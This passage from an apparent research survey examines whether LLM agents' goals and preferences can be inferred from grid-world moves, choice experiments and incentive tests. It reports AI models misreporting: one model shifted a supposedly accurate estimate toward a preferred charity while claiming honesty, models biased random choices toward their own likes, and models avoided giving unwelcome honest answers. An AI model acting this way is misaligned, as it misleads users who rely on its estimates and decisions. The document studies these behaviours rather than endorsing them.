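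Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction doesn't always override this. The prompt may also be partly responsible. All the grids with keys used the same instructions, which explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. An agent that read this might go for a key because it mistakenly believed it needed one. Deleting that passage, or drawing the key as a meaningless symbol, would help to show whether the cause is a false belief or a learned attraction. The distinction matters for prediction because an agent with a false belief should stop making the detour once somebody tells it that there are no doors.

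### A value model fitted to the agent's moves

Okcu and colleagues inferred what the agent valued from its behaviour, whereas Arghal and colleagues compared the agent with a planner whose goal they already knew. Okcu's team recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B over 200 runs on a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. A state consisted of the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, which gave 142 possible states. The prompt left out earlier moves, so the agent's choice could depend only on the current state.

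Their method is a one-step form of inverse reinforcement learning:

P(a | s) = exp(β × g(T(s, a))) / Σ_b exp(β × g(T(s, b)))

T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and g is the value of that state to the agent. The method is "one-step" because it compares only the states the agent could reach with its next move. The value function, g(s) = θ · φ(s), is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(s), which are taken from the model's internal activations and averaged over the agent's visits to s. Okcu and colleagues set β to 1 and chose the weights θ that made the agent's recorded moves most probable.

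As mentioned earlier, this model predicted 29.2% of the held-out moves the agent made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. These figures alone don't show whether the agent had no stable preferences or the method failed to find them.

A control experiment on a separate grid with four rooms points towards the method. There the model predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves with a planner's optimal moves, but kept the activations and training procedure the same, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The second figure measures agreement with the planner rather than the agent, but it shows that the activations contain enough information to learn the way to the goal.

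Ties between equally good moves could explain part of the difference, but not most of it. The planner may break ties by a fixed rule while the agent varies its choice, which makes the agent harder to predict. But only 36.9% of the moves predicted by the model trained on the agent's behaviour were optimal. If that model had learned that the agent wanted to reach the goal, and only had to guess between equally good moves, nearly all its predictions would have been optimal. An observer who took the fitted values literally would conclude that the agent often preferred to be somewhere off the route.

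### Comparison with a planner that assumes the stated goal

The natural alternative to the fitted values is a planner that assumes the agent is doing what the prompt says. Okcu and colleagues don't report how often the agent's final moves were optimal, which we would need to know to judge how well this planner would predict them. The closest figure they give is for the move the agent favoured during its reasoning, which was optimal 76.7% of the time, as mentioned earlier. Its final moves were probably optimal somewhat more often, since reasoning tends to help. The same model's moves were optimal 98.7% of the time in the grids with a key and a locked door that Arghal and colleagues used.

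These percentages count any move on a shortest route as correct, whereas the fitted model had to predict the exact move. When two moves are equally good, the planner can only pick one at random. If 76.7% of the agent's moves were optimal and half of the steps had a two-way tie, the planner would predict the exact move 57.5% of the time, well above the fitted model's 45.2%. If every step had a two-way tie, it would be right only 38% of the time. The grid had 39 open squares, so ties were probably common, but it is unlikely that every step had one. The planner would most likely have been more accurate than the fitted model, though we can't be sure without the count of ties. It could also improve by learning which of two equally good moves this agent tends to choose.

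The two methods also use different information. The planner reads the map, while the fitted model has thousands of activation values for each state and at most 142 states to learn from. Many weightings would therefore fit the training moves, and some would predict badly elsewhere. A model with a few meaningful features, such as the distance to the goal and the distance to the key, would be a fairer test of whether IRL can recover an agent's goals. It would also carry over to new maps. The fitted g assigns a value to each square of one grid without representing why the square is valuable, so it can't be used directly to predict what the agent would do if the goal moved.

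This comparison is therefore weak evidence against rational-agent models in general. The stated goal predicted the agent's moves well, and the inferred one poorly.

### The belief–action gap

Okcu and colleagues used their fitted values to ask a further question, which is whether the agent's bad moves came from not knowing where it was or from not acting on what it knew. They measured a move's regret, which is how much less valuable its result is than the best available:

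regret(s, a) = max_b g(T(s, b)) − g(T(s, a))

A probe gave the agent's apparent beliefs as a probability for each possible state. Averaging regret over these probabilities gives the expected regret, which splits into two parts. The belief–action gap is the value the agent loses by not choosing the best single move given its beliefs. The value of perfect information is what it would gain by learning the true state before choosing the best move.

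In an example the researchers constructed, the agent moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average given its beliefs, when moving up would have been worth 3.95. If the agent could learn its exact position before choosing, it could expect 5.34. The belief–action gap is therefore 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, the value of perfect information is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39, and the expected regret is their sum, 2.87.

The table gives the averages over all 3,194 real decisions.

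| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs and values, even though the beliefs they could decode became vaguer. The direction of the result is plausible, but the sizes are hard to interpret. They fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it. The second set fitted better, which by itself would tend to shrink the measured gap between the agent's moves and its beliefs and values. The vagueness may also come largely from the probe. The whole map was in the prompt at every step, yet the probe identified the agent's exact square on only 34.8% of held-out examples before reasoning and 13.1% after. Regret is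 also measured relative to the fitted values, so a good step towards the goal can have high regret if those values are wrong.

Three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall give some direct evidence of a gap between the agent's moves and the model's answers. When the researchers showed the model the same map and asked about that direction, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. An observer who saw only the moves might have inferred that the agent believed the way was open. The answers count against that inference, although a direct question may lead the model to check something it ignored when choosing a move. Three selected cases can't show how common such mistakes are.

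The Boltzmann rule predicts that an agent will walk into a wall more often than it steps backwards, because walking into a wall wastes one step and stepping backwards wastes two. A person who knew that the agent had the map would probably expect the opposite.

Further experiments suggest that the agent's written reasoning has a large influence on its moves, separate from that of the prompt. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. They also interrupted the agent's reasoning with a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The agent switched to that choice every time if its probability for the move it made without the interruption was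 below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more.

A mistake early in the reasoning can affect the move, even when the map and the goal are clear. A model that predicts the move from the goal and map alone misses this effect. An observer who can read the reasoning has a big advantage, because the agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

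### Measuring blocks

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these in early 2025, with models that are now old. Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random])

R is the agent's score on the task, R_random is the score of an agent that acts at random, and R_able is the best score possible for an agent with the same relevant abilities. A weak agent that does its best scores 1, and so does a strong agent that does its best. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, measures how well a goal predicts an agent's actions, without adjusting for what the agent is able to do.)

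In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure any block any number of times, with a typical error of about 10%. To estimate R_able, the researchers first had each model measure a single block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

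With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair is 17 cm. If a model could measure well enough to reach 16.8 cm but its towers averaged 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness would be (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67. R_able, here 16.8 cm, is in effect a rational-agent forecast based on what the model can do on each part of the task. A score below 1 means the forecast was too high.

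The prediction was too optimistic for most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and remarked that it should probably measure them again, but it built its towers without doing so, and they were not the best ones available.

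Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, though, because measuring the short blocks again wastes effort. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models were not just being efficient, since most of them didn't choose the best blocks. They also led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main problem.

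An inverse planner would probably explain the behaviour by assigning a penalty to each measurement. This may be right, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. But the model could equally have cared little about the tower's height or been overconfident about its first reading. These explanations predict different responses to noisier readings. An agent that understands the noise and cares about the tower should measure more, while one that trusts its first reading should not.

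*GDM paper*, an online post about the study, objects that the measure was already close to its ceiling, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95%, and that it works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. If the best models of early 2025 were that close to the maximum score, a forecast that assumes they use all their abilities would have been nearly right for them on these tasks.

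### Newer models

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) later tested such a model, Gemini 3 Pro, on much larger block problems. Given towers of blocks, the model had to write a complete plan for building a new tower from chosen blocks. It produced optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 chosen blocks, while two standard planning programs reached their limit at about 25.

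The paper's totals only partly support its description of the model as following the optimal plan length closely until it fails altogether. About 58% of the plans in this test were valid, and the model found an optimal plan for 21% of the problems, so most of the valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower held two of the chosen blocks instead of one, the model still produced valid plans about 58% of the time, but only 10% were optimal and the valid ones were typically 25–35% too long.

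Bohnet and colleagues think the model had learned an efficient method for the simpler problems and fell back on a cruder one when the blocks got in each other's way. Boltzmann noise describes this poorly. Under the trajectory version of the rule, with one point lost per action and β = 1, a particular plan with 130 actions is exp(−30) times as likely as one with 100. An observer who trusted that calculation would look for another goal to explain the extra moves, such as wanting more blocks on the table. An observer who knew about the cruder method could predict the extra moves and still attribute the original goal to the model.

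Stronger models also have trouble when part of the map is hidden. Arghal and colleagues tested agents in grids where they could see only three cells around them and whatever they had already uncovered. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, revisited places it had already explored and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did not walk into walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned mostly about the next step and hardly mentioned earlier ones. An inverse planner would treat a return to a known dead end as evidence that the agent has a goal there.

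Agents in newer experiments still stop gathering information too soon. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents have to recognise a handwritten digit that they can inspect only bit by bit. Several answered after using a small fraction of a budget that would have let them see the whole picture. The study suggests that a familiar stroke led them to guess the digit early. If so, the agents were overconfident, and an observer who instead thought they disliked looking would wrongly expect them to stop just as early on unfamiliar shapes.

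*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found something like the belief–action gap in agents that use search tools, mostly with small models (7 or 8 billion parameters). The agents could judge whether a result was useful, but rarely used that judgement to decide when to stop. Telling them they could answer without evidence didn't fix this. Qwen3-8B then stopped earlier, but without regard to what it had found. On questions where the source would have started working after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. An observer might infer that the agent gave no weight to the effort of searching under one prompt and a lot under the other, but it wasn't weighing the evidence against that effort under either prompt.

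### What real tools would change

The stated goal predicts well in a grid partly because an instruction like "Reach G in as few steps as possible" ranks every route. Hundreds of flights would satisfy "Book a trip in time for the meeting", so a planner that took it literally would have to guess among far more equally good options, and the trade-offs that the instruction omits would matter much more. Recovering those trade-offs is the main reason to use inverse planning on an agent whose instructions are already known, but grid worlds provide little evidence about whether it can do so.

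The observer of a grid world also has a perfect model of the environment, because moving right always leads to the next square unless something is in the way. Nobody knows in advance what a flight search will return, so an observer of the booking agent would have to estimate the value of searching, and could mistake errors in that estimate for the agent's preferences. The booking agent's actions are also harder to define, since a tool call can have many arguments, while a grid has four moves.

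Mistakes in a grid do little harm and are easy to reverse, and in the fully visible grids the agent gets a complete, updated map at every step. A booking agent may have to rely on a summary of its earlier calls, and it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in tool-using agents, reports that agents which get most individual tool calls right often fail the task as a whole. This is partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. An agent could fail this often even if it pursued its goal as well as it could at every step, so a low success rate on a long task is weak evidence about the agent's goal.

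Grids may also make LLM agents look worse than they are. Arghal and colleagues suspect that models struggle with hidden maps because they see few such problems in training. Developers train models heavily on coding, so an agent may plan better when fixing a bug than when crossing a maze. We therefore can't assume that a value of β or a planning limit estimated in a grid applies to software work, even for the same model.

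## Choice experiments and whether fitted preferences carry over to tasks

The prompt in the grid experiments included the full goal, but the booking agent's instruction leaves out how much more to pay for a direct flight. An observer could try to estimate how much more the agent will pay by offering it many pairs of flights and recording its choices. Economists study people this way, and researchers now do the same with language models. In most of the experiments on language models, the model answers questions without tools, so the results apply more to the model inside a scaffold than to the scaffold as a whole.

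### From choices to a utility function

The experimenter turns choices into utilities by fitting one number to each option so that the differences between the numbers explain the choices. The Bradley–Terry model does this with the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β fixed at 1. Elo ratings, used in chess, use the same model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A Thurstonian model instead gives each option a bell curve of possible utilities, and assumes that the agent draws a value from each curve and picks the option with the higher value.

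The Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit an agent's choices, because it uses only 72 numbers, one per option, to describe choices across 2,556 pairs. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of numbers reproduces its choices. Researchers call preferences coherent when a single ranking fits nearly all the choices.

The experimenter can hold back some of the pairs and check whether the ranking predicts the agent's choices on them. If it does, the agent answers one type of question consistently. But an agent could rank airlines the same way whenever it is asked and still book every flight by price, so the ranking also has to predict what the agent does when nobody asks it to compare options.

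### Error costs in medical decisions

When a choice has uncertain results, the experimenter needs to know the agent's beliefs before inferring its utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured the two separately. They gave four language models descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or infant colic. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it stated the probability p that the patient had the condition. The expected cost of each decision is then

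- diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP
- rule out: p × c_FN
- defer: c_defer

Here c_FP is the cost of a false positive, c_FN the cost of a false negative, and c_defer the cost of deferring the decision. The researchers assumed that the LLM followed the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1, which economists call a logit model, and chose the three costs that made the LLM's decisions most probable.

Suppose a false diagnosis costs 1, a missed disease costs 2 and deferring costs 0.5, and the LLM assigns a 30% probability to disease. Diagnosing then has an expected cost of 0.7, ruling out 0.6 and deferring 0.5. Deferring is best, but the logit model gives it a probability of only 37%. Multiplying all three costs by ten raises that to 67% without changing which decision is best. The size of the fitted costs therefore reflects how consistently the LLM chooses, and their ratios reflect how it trades one error against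 another.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given its stated belief and a set of costs. The last column uses costs that the model itself stated, and the other columns use costs fitted to its decisions under each prompt.

| Model | Patient description only | Model's own probability added | True probability added | Costs specified | Self-reported costs |
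|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 | 41.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 | 54.8 |

With only the patient description, the fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions. The self-reported costs matched 24% to 58%, or 28% to 60% when the model named them for a specific patient.

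The percentages for fitted costs measure fit rather than prediction, because the researchers chose the costs and scored them on the same cases. They chose only three numbers, so this probably didn't inflate the scores much. A bigger problem is that some models deferred almost every time. On the diabetes cases, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made the choice implied by its fitted costs 98.6% of the time, and never made the one implied by its self-reported costs. A model that gave nearly every patient the same answer would produce this pattern, and an observer could predict its answers without knowing any costs.

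The prompt also makes deferral hard to interpret. The question was whether the model could make a decision, and "No" counted as deferring. A model might answer "No" because the description seemed to give too little information, without weighing the harm from delay against the harm from a mistake.

The comparison with self-reports also isn't quite fair. The researchers chose the fitted costs to match the decisions, but nobody adjusted the self-reported costs. The self-report prompt also asked what the relative costs *should* be. A doctor might sincerely think that a missed diagnosis should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still not act that way. The gap is large enough that an observer shouldn't substitute a model's stated costs for its decisions, but it doesn't clearly show that the models misdescribe themselves.

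Errors in the stated probabilities seem to matter less. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the median cost ratios for the basic prompt changed by at most 2.5%. But a model that always deferred would pass this check whatever it believed.

### When the prompt supplies costs or probabilities

If a model has stable costs and beliefs, an observer should be able to predict the effect of a prompt that changes one of them. To test this, Yamin and colleagues simulated a rational agent with the model's fitted costs and stated probabilities. They then simulated the agent again, replacing the fitted costs with ones that a prompt would tell the model to use. They calculated the total cost of errors in both simulations, using the prompted costs and the patients' true conditions, and took the difference as the predicted reduction. Finally, they gave the model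 the prompt and calculated the actual reduction.

The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. This is the study's best evidence that the fitted costs are meaningful, since the prediction did not use the decisions that followed the prompt, but it is still fairly weak. The correlation measures whether larger predicted reductions went with larger actual ones, not whether the predictions were the right size. And where a model's original decisions were very costly by the new standard, almost any movement in the right direction would have produced a large reduction, so some correlation would be likely even if the simulated agent were a poor model of its behaviour.

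Refitting the costs to the decisions that followed the prompt raised the correlation to 0.91. This suggests most of the error came from models adopting the requested costs imperfectly. But an observer couldn't have used the refitted costs to forecast those decisions, because the costs were estimated from them.

The same test on beliefs failed. The researchers told the models the true probability that each patient had the condition and predicted the benefit by updating the simulated agent's beliefs while keeping its costs fixed. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when the researchers also refitted the costs, because the models deferred less once a probability appeared in the prompt, as if the cost of delay had risen.

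This is a problem for the idea that the models had a fixed goal. Learning a probability should change what an agent believes about the patient, but not how bad it thinks a missed diagnosis is. The effect appeared even when the prompt supplied the model's own earlier estimate, which contained no new information about the patient. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive and 2 for a false negative, and a model thinks there is a 30% chance of disease. If it defers, the penalty for deferring must be below 0.6, the expected penalty for ruling the disease out. If the prompt then repeats the 30% figure and the model rules the disease out, the penalty for deferring must be above 0.6. Noise could explain an occasional reversal like this, but not a consistent shift.

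The costs fitted under one prompt gave bad predictions under another prompt that should not have changed them. The model could still have a fixed goal if the probability it states in one conversation isn't the belief it acts on in another. Perhaps it decides from a vague impression of the patient and uses a number only when it sees one. This is plausible and would fit the belief–action gap in the grid experiments, but the observer still can't measure the belief they would need to make the forecast.

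### Utility engineering

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran choice experiments on a much wider range of outcomes, in a programme they called utility engineering. They asked models to choose between states of the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse, and fitted a utility to each state. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that preferences became stronger and more coherent as models became more capable.

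Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement with seven newer models. Each model chose between outcomes in four domains. Three domains involved saving some number of people of a given religion, people from a given country, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The researchers held back 5% of the pairs and fitted a Thurstonian model to the rest for each combination of language model and domain. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%.

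These choices are clearly not random. But the models had already compared the outcomes in the held-back pairs with other outcomes, so the test didn't measure whether the ranking predicts preferences about new ones. Many of the pairs must also have been easy to predict, because they set a large number of lives against a small one. In the religion domain, every model's three favourite outcomes involved saving 1,000 people and its three least favourite involved saving one. Always predicting the larger number would probably have worked well there. Average accuracy was 98.6% for religions and 92.1% for policies, where that rule couldn't be used.

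*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the study, describes most of the rankings as sensible, with humans above animals and elephants above cockroaches. The rankings also reproduced some disturbing results from earlier work. The models ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. Rankings like these would be a serious safety problem if they guided an agent's actions.

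A common objection to choice experiments is that the model's choice has no consequences, so its answer may show only which description it would normally endorse. Another is that the fitted utilities may depend on the type of question, since a single ranking can fit the answers to one type very well and still disagree with the answers to another.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $220 for a connecting flight and $320 for a direct one, and the actual fares are $180 and $260. The person gains $40 from the connecting flight and $60 from the direct one, so they would be indifferent between the two if the direct flight cost $20 more.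 If the model is asked for that price increase outright, its answers should average $20.

Ford's team found large gaps between the two types of answer. They compared averages over repeated calls, so random variation doesn't explain the gaps, and no assignment of dollar values to the items could remove them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the gaps don't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent. For a booking agent, this result is arguably more important than one about its own preferences, because part of its task is to estimate what the user would pay.

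### Preferred outcomes as incentives

After fitting the rankings, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. Three other language models, which couldn't see the incentive, judged which piece of work was better.

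The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first condition in each row, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
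| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcomes made almost no difference, and even the upper end of the interval is a small effect. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so the overall effect on quality was smaller still. The high-ranked outcomes had no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the effort instruction worked in 25.

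Some explanations for this null result don't hold up well. The effect showed no reliable trend as the gap between the utilities widened, though it should have grown if the utilities had simply been too close together. It also didn't appear when the models could reason before writing essays. The models weren't already doing their best, because telling them to make an effort improved their work even when both versions of the prompt offered funding for a children's hospital.

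It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe the offer. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that it is difficult to make an essay contest with human lives at stake seem realistic. The research team replied that a more vivid prompt might hint at what the researchers wanted, and that other people can try other scenarios. Another difficulty is that, outside the policy domain, the low-ranked outcomes were still good. An agent that hardly minded effort would try as hard to save one life as to save a thousand. But such an agent should also try harder than one with nothing at stake, and the models did no better with high-ranked outcomes than in a contest with no stated outcome.

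The models did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequence had some effect on their work. The researchers chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because the causes ranked low in any model's fitted preferences. The drop in quality may therefore be a mild form of refusal. Someone who knew how developers train models could have predicted it without a choice experiment.

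### Advice, refusals and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect several kinds of behaviour without instructions to act on them. They asked five models to choose between 72 potential donation recipients and converted the choices into Elo ratings. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

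When a user in a new conversation asked which of two recipients to donate to, the recommendations followed the models' preferences almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The ranking carried over to a new conversation, but the new question was very close to the old one. The prompt about choosing between two recipients also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

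The refusals are more revealing, because nothing in the prompt asked about them. All five models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on recipients they ranked high, they almost always said the decision was personal, but for recipients they ranked low, they often gave other reasons.

The link mostly disappeared when the researchers measured performance. They gave the models reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would help the user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, so knowing its ranking perfectly would barely help predict whether its next answer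 would be right.

Slama's team then tested agents that had a command line, Python and web search on 53 general-assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges. Each task would benefit one of the model's five favourite or five least favourite recipients. The team ran each combination of task and recipient five times and found no significant effect in any model.

The test could have missed a small effect, though. Each model did 1,325 runs of the general-assistant tasks for favourites and 1,325 for the others. If the runs were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four percentage points in the success rate. For the hacking challenges, with 400 runs on each side, the figure is about seven. An effect as small as the one in the reading test would be indistinguishable from chance. The results do make it unlikely that the agents were giving up on many tasks because they disliked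 who would benefit.

Success rates also omit much of what an agent does. An agent could search less carefully for a disliked recipient and still find the answer. An observer using a ranking in inverse planning would want to know whether it predicts individual tool calls, but the study measured only whether the final answer was correct.

### Choosing which task to do

Wang and colleagues tried to make the choices more realistic by requiring each of the 20 models they tested to start on whichever task it picked. They therefore describe the preferences as revealed rather than stated.

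In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. For outputs of the same length, they picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 180 real questions from Quora and 20 synthetic ones. The synthetic questions were designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything, and nearly every model preferred them to all the other types. Models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The gap between the most and least popular types was usually more than 600 Elo points. A gap of 600 corresponds to choosing the more popular type 97% of the time.

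The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic work assignments. The models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work, and to avoid real estate. These tasks come closest to the work of an LLM agent, but the researchers cut each response off after 300 tokens. The models didn't know about the cutoff, so their choices were still genuine, but the experiment can't show whether they would have done better on the tasks they preferred.

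The choices alone don't show why the models made them. A model may choose to sort fewer words because it finds sorting tedious, which concerns its utility, or because it expects to make more mistakes in a long list, which concerns its beliefs. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by giving the model a sorting tool that never makes errors and seeing whether it still chooses the shorter list. Some of the appeal of the synthetic questions may also come from their prose, since language models wrote them and the study found that models prefer well-written questions.

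Like Mazeika's team, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of inconsistent cycles was −0.67. Part of this may come from weaker models choosing an option because of its position in the prompt. When models with a strong position bias were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions but only −0.25 for the professional tasks, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model incoherent if its preferences depend on the order of the options, whatever the reason. That is fair for judging whether a utility function describes the model, but someone trying to forecast its behaviour would do better to include the position bias.

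The preferences did not carry over neatly to work with tools. When the models could write whatever they wanted, 84% of their essays were contemplative, with memory and attention as the most common themes. When they had free time with a command line and web access, their behaviour diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, which the essays gave little reason to expect.

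### Requests that leave room for a preference

The incentive experiment and the tests with tools suggest that preferences hardly affect how well a model works. However, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found clear effects in tasks where the model had more freedom over its answer.

In one experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities and were later asked to choose between two of them at random on behalf of a group of friends. A random choice shouldn't depend on the ratings. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. With a tool that returned the current time, which the model could have used to make a fair choice, the correlation was still 0.53. GPT-5.5 often looked up the time before deciding which digits would favour which activity. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation dropped to 0.14.

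An observer who had fitted GPT-5.5's preferences could therefore have predicted its choices well in the first setting and hardly at all in the last, even though its ratings were the same throughout. A coin leaves little room for interpretation because the obvious rule is heads for the first option and tails for the second. The ratings may also reflect something other than the model's own preferences, because its estimates of how good each activity would be for the user predicted its choices nearly as well.

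In another task, a user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 kept lowering its estimate from 54 million until it fell below the threshold of 40 million, while repeating that it was giving its honest view.

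Differences between the tasks may explain why the promise of a good outcome had an effect here but not in the essay contest. In the bet, the model could secure the good outcome by choosing a different number, which nobody could show was wrong, whereas to win the contest it had to write a better essay. The bet also set good causes against bad ones, so its result is closer to the effect of harmful causes in the contest than to the comparison between high- and low-ranked outcomes.

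Betley and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of effort in a tool-using agent. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to various recipients, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

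This is the strongest evidence against the view that fitted preferences have no influence on effort, but each model had fewer than 20 recipients, so the correlation for Gemini could well be due to chance. The test also measured persistence rather than quality. When a payment has failed three times, a sensible agent could either try again or ask the user what to do. The instruction doesn't specify which, so this is another case where a preference could affect the choice.

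A utility function over recipients wouldn't explain all of the behaviour either. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, harder even than when the researchers assigned them the same recipients. To explain this, an observer would have to add a preference for having made the choice, or suppose that the instruction to choose had changed how the models interpreted the task.

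### What a coherent ranking predicts

The experiments suggest that a coherent ranking is a good guide to further choices from the same list, and to advice that amounts to such a choice. It can also predict refusals and judgement calls when several responses would satisfy the user. It has been much less useful for predicting the quality of the work. For example, the booking agent's known preference between two airlines might predict which flight it picks when the fares and times are the same, but it would be little help in predicting whether the agent checks the calendar properly before booking.

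This pattern makes sense if training to be helpful dominates when the request determines what a good answer is, and weaker tendencies affect behaviour when it doesn't. Slama and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, but also suggest that the rankings may be learned associations with little connection to action. Either explanation fits the null results. The effects on persistence and supposedly random choices count somewhat against the second, at least for the models Betley's team tested.

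Coherent answers about which recipient is better also don't establish how much extra work, money or risk an agent would accept for the better one. The medical study came closest to measuring such trade-offs, and the trade-offs implied by the answers changed when a probability appeared in the prompt.

None of these studies makes quite the comparison needed to show how useful a model's own preferences are for prediction. In Wang's experiment with Quora questions, the median correlation between two models' ratings of the question types was about 0.79, so an observer who had never tested a particular model could forecast many of its choices from the average ranking of the others. Similarly, general opinion about the recipients may predict many of a model's choices in donation advice. A harder test would be whether a model's fitted preferences forecast its choices better than the average ranking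 does on tasks where the model ranks the options unusually.

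## Strategic games and models that fit preferences and errors together

Suppose the booking agent is haggling with a hotel's agent over a room and accepts the first offer, $200. It may not mind paying that much, or it may prefer a lower price but expect the hotel's agent to refuse one. It may also not have considered that a counter-offer could bring a better price two messages later. In a strategic game, an action depends on the agent's preferences, what it expects others to do and how far ahead it plans. An observer who is wrong about the agent's expectations or planning will probably also be wrong about its goal.

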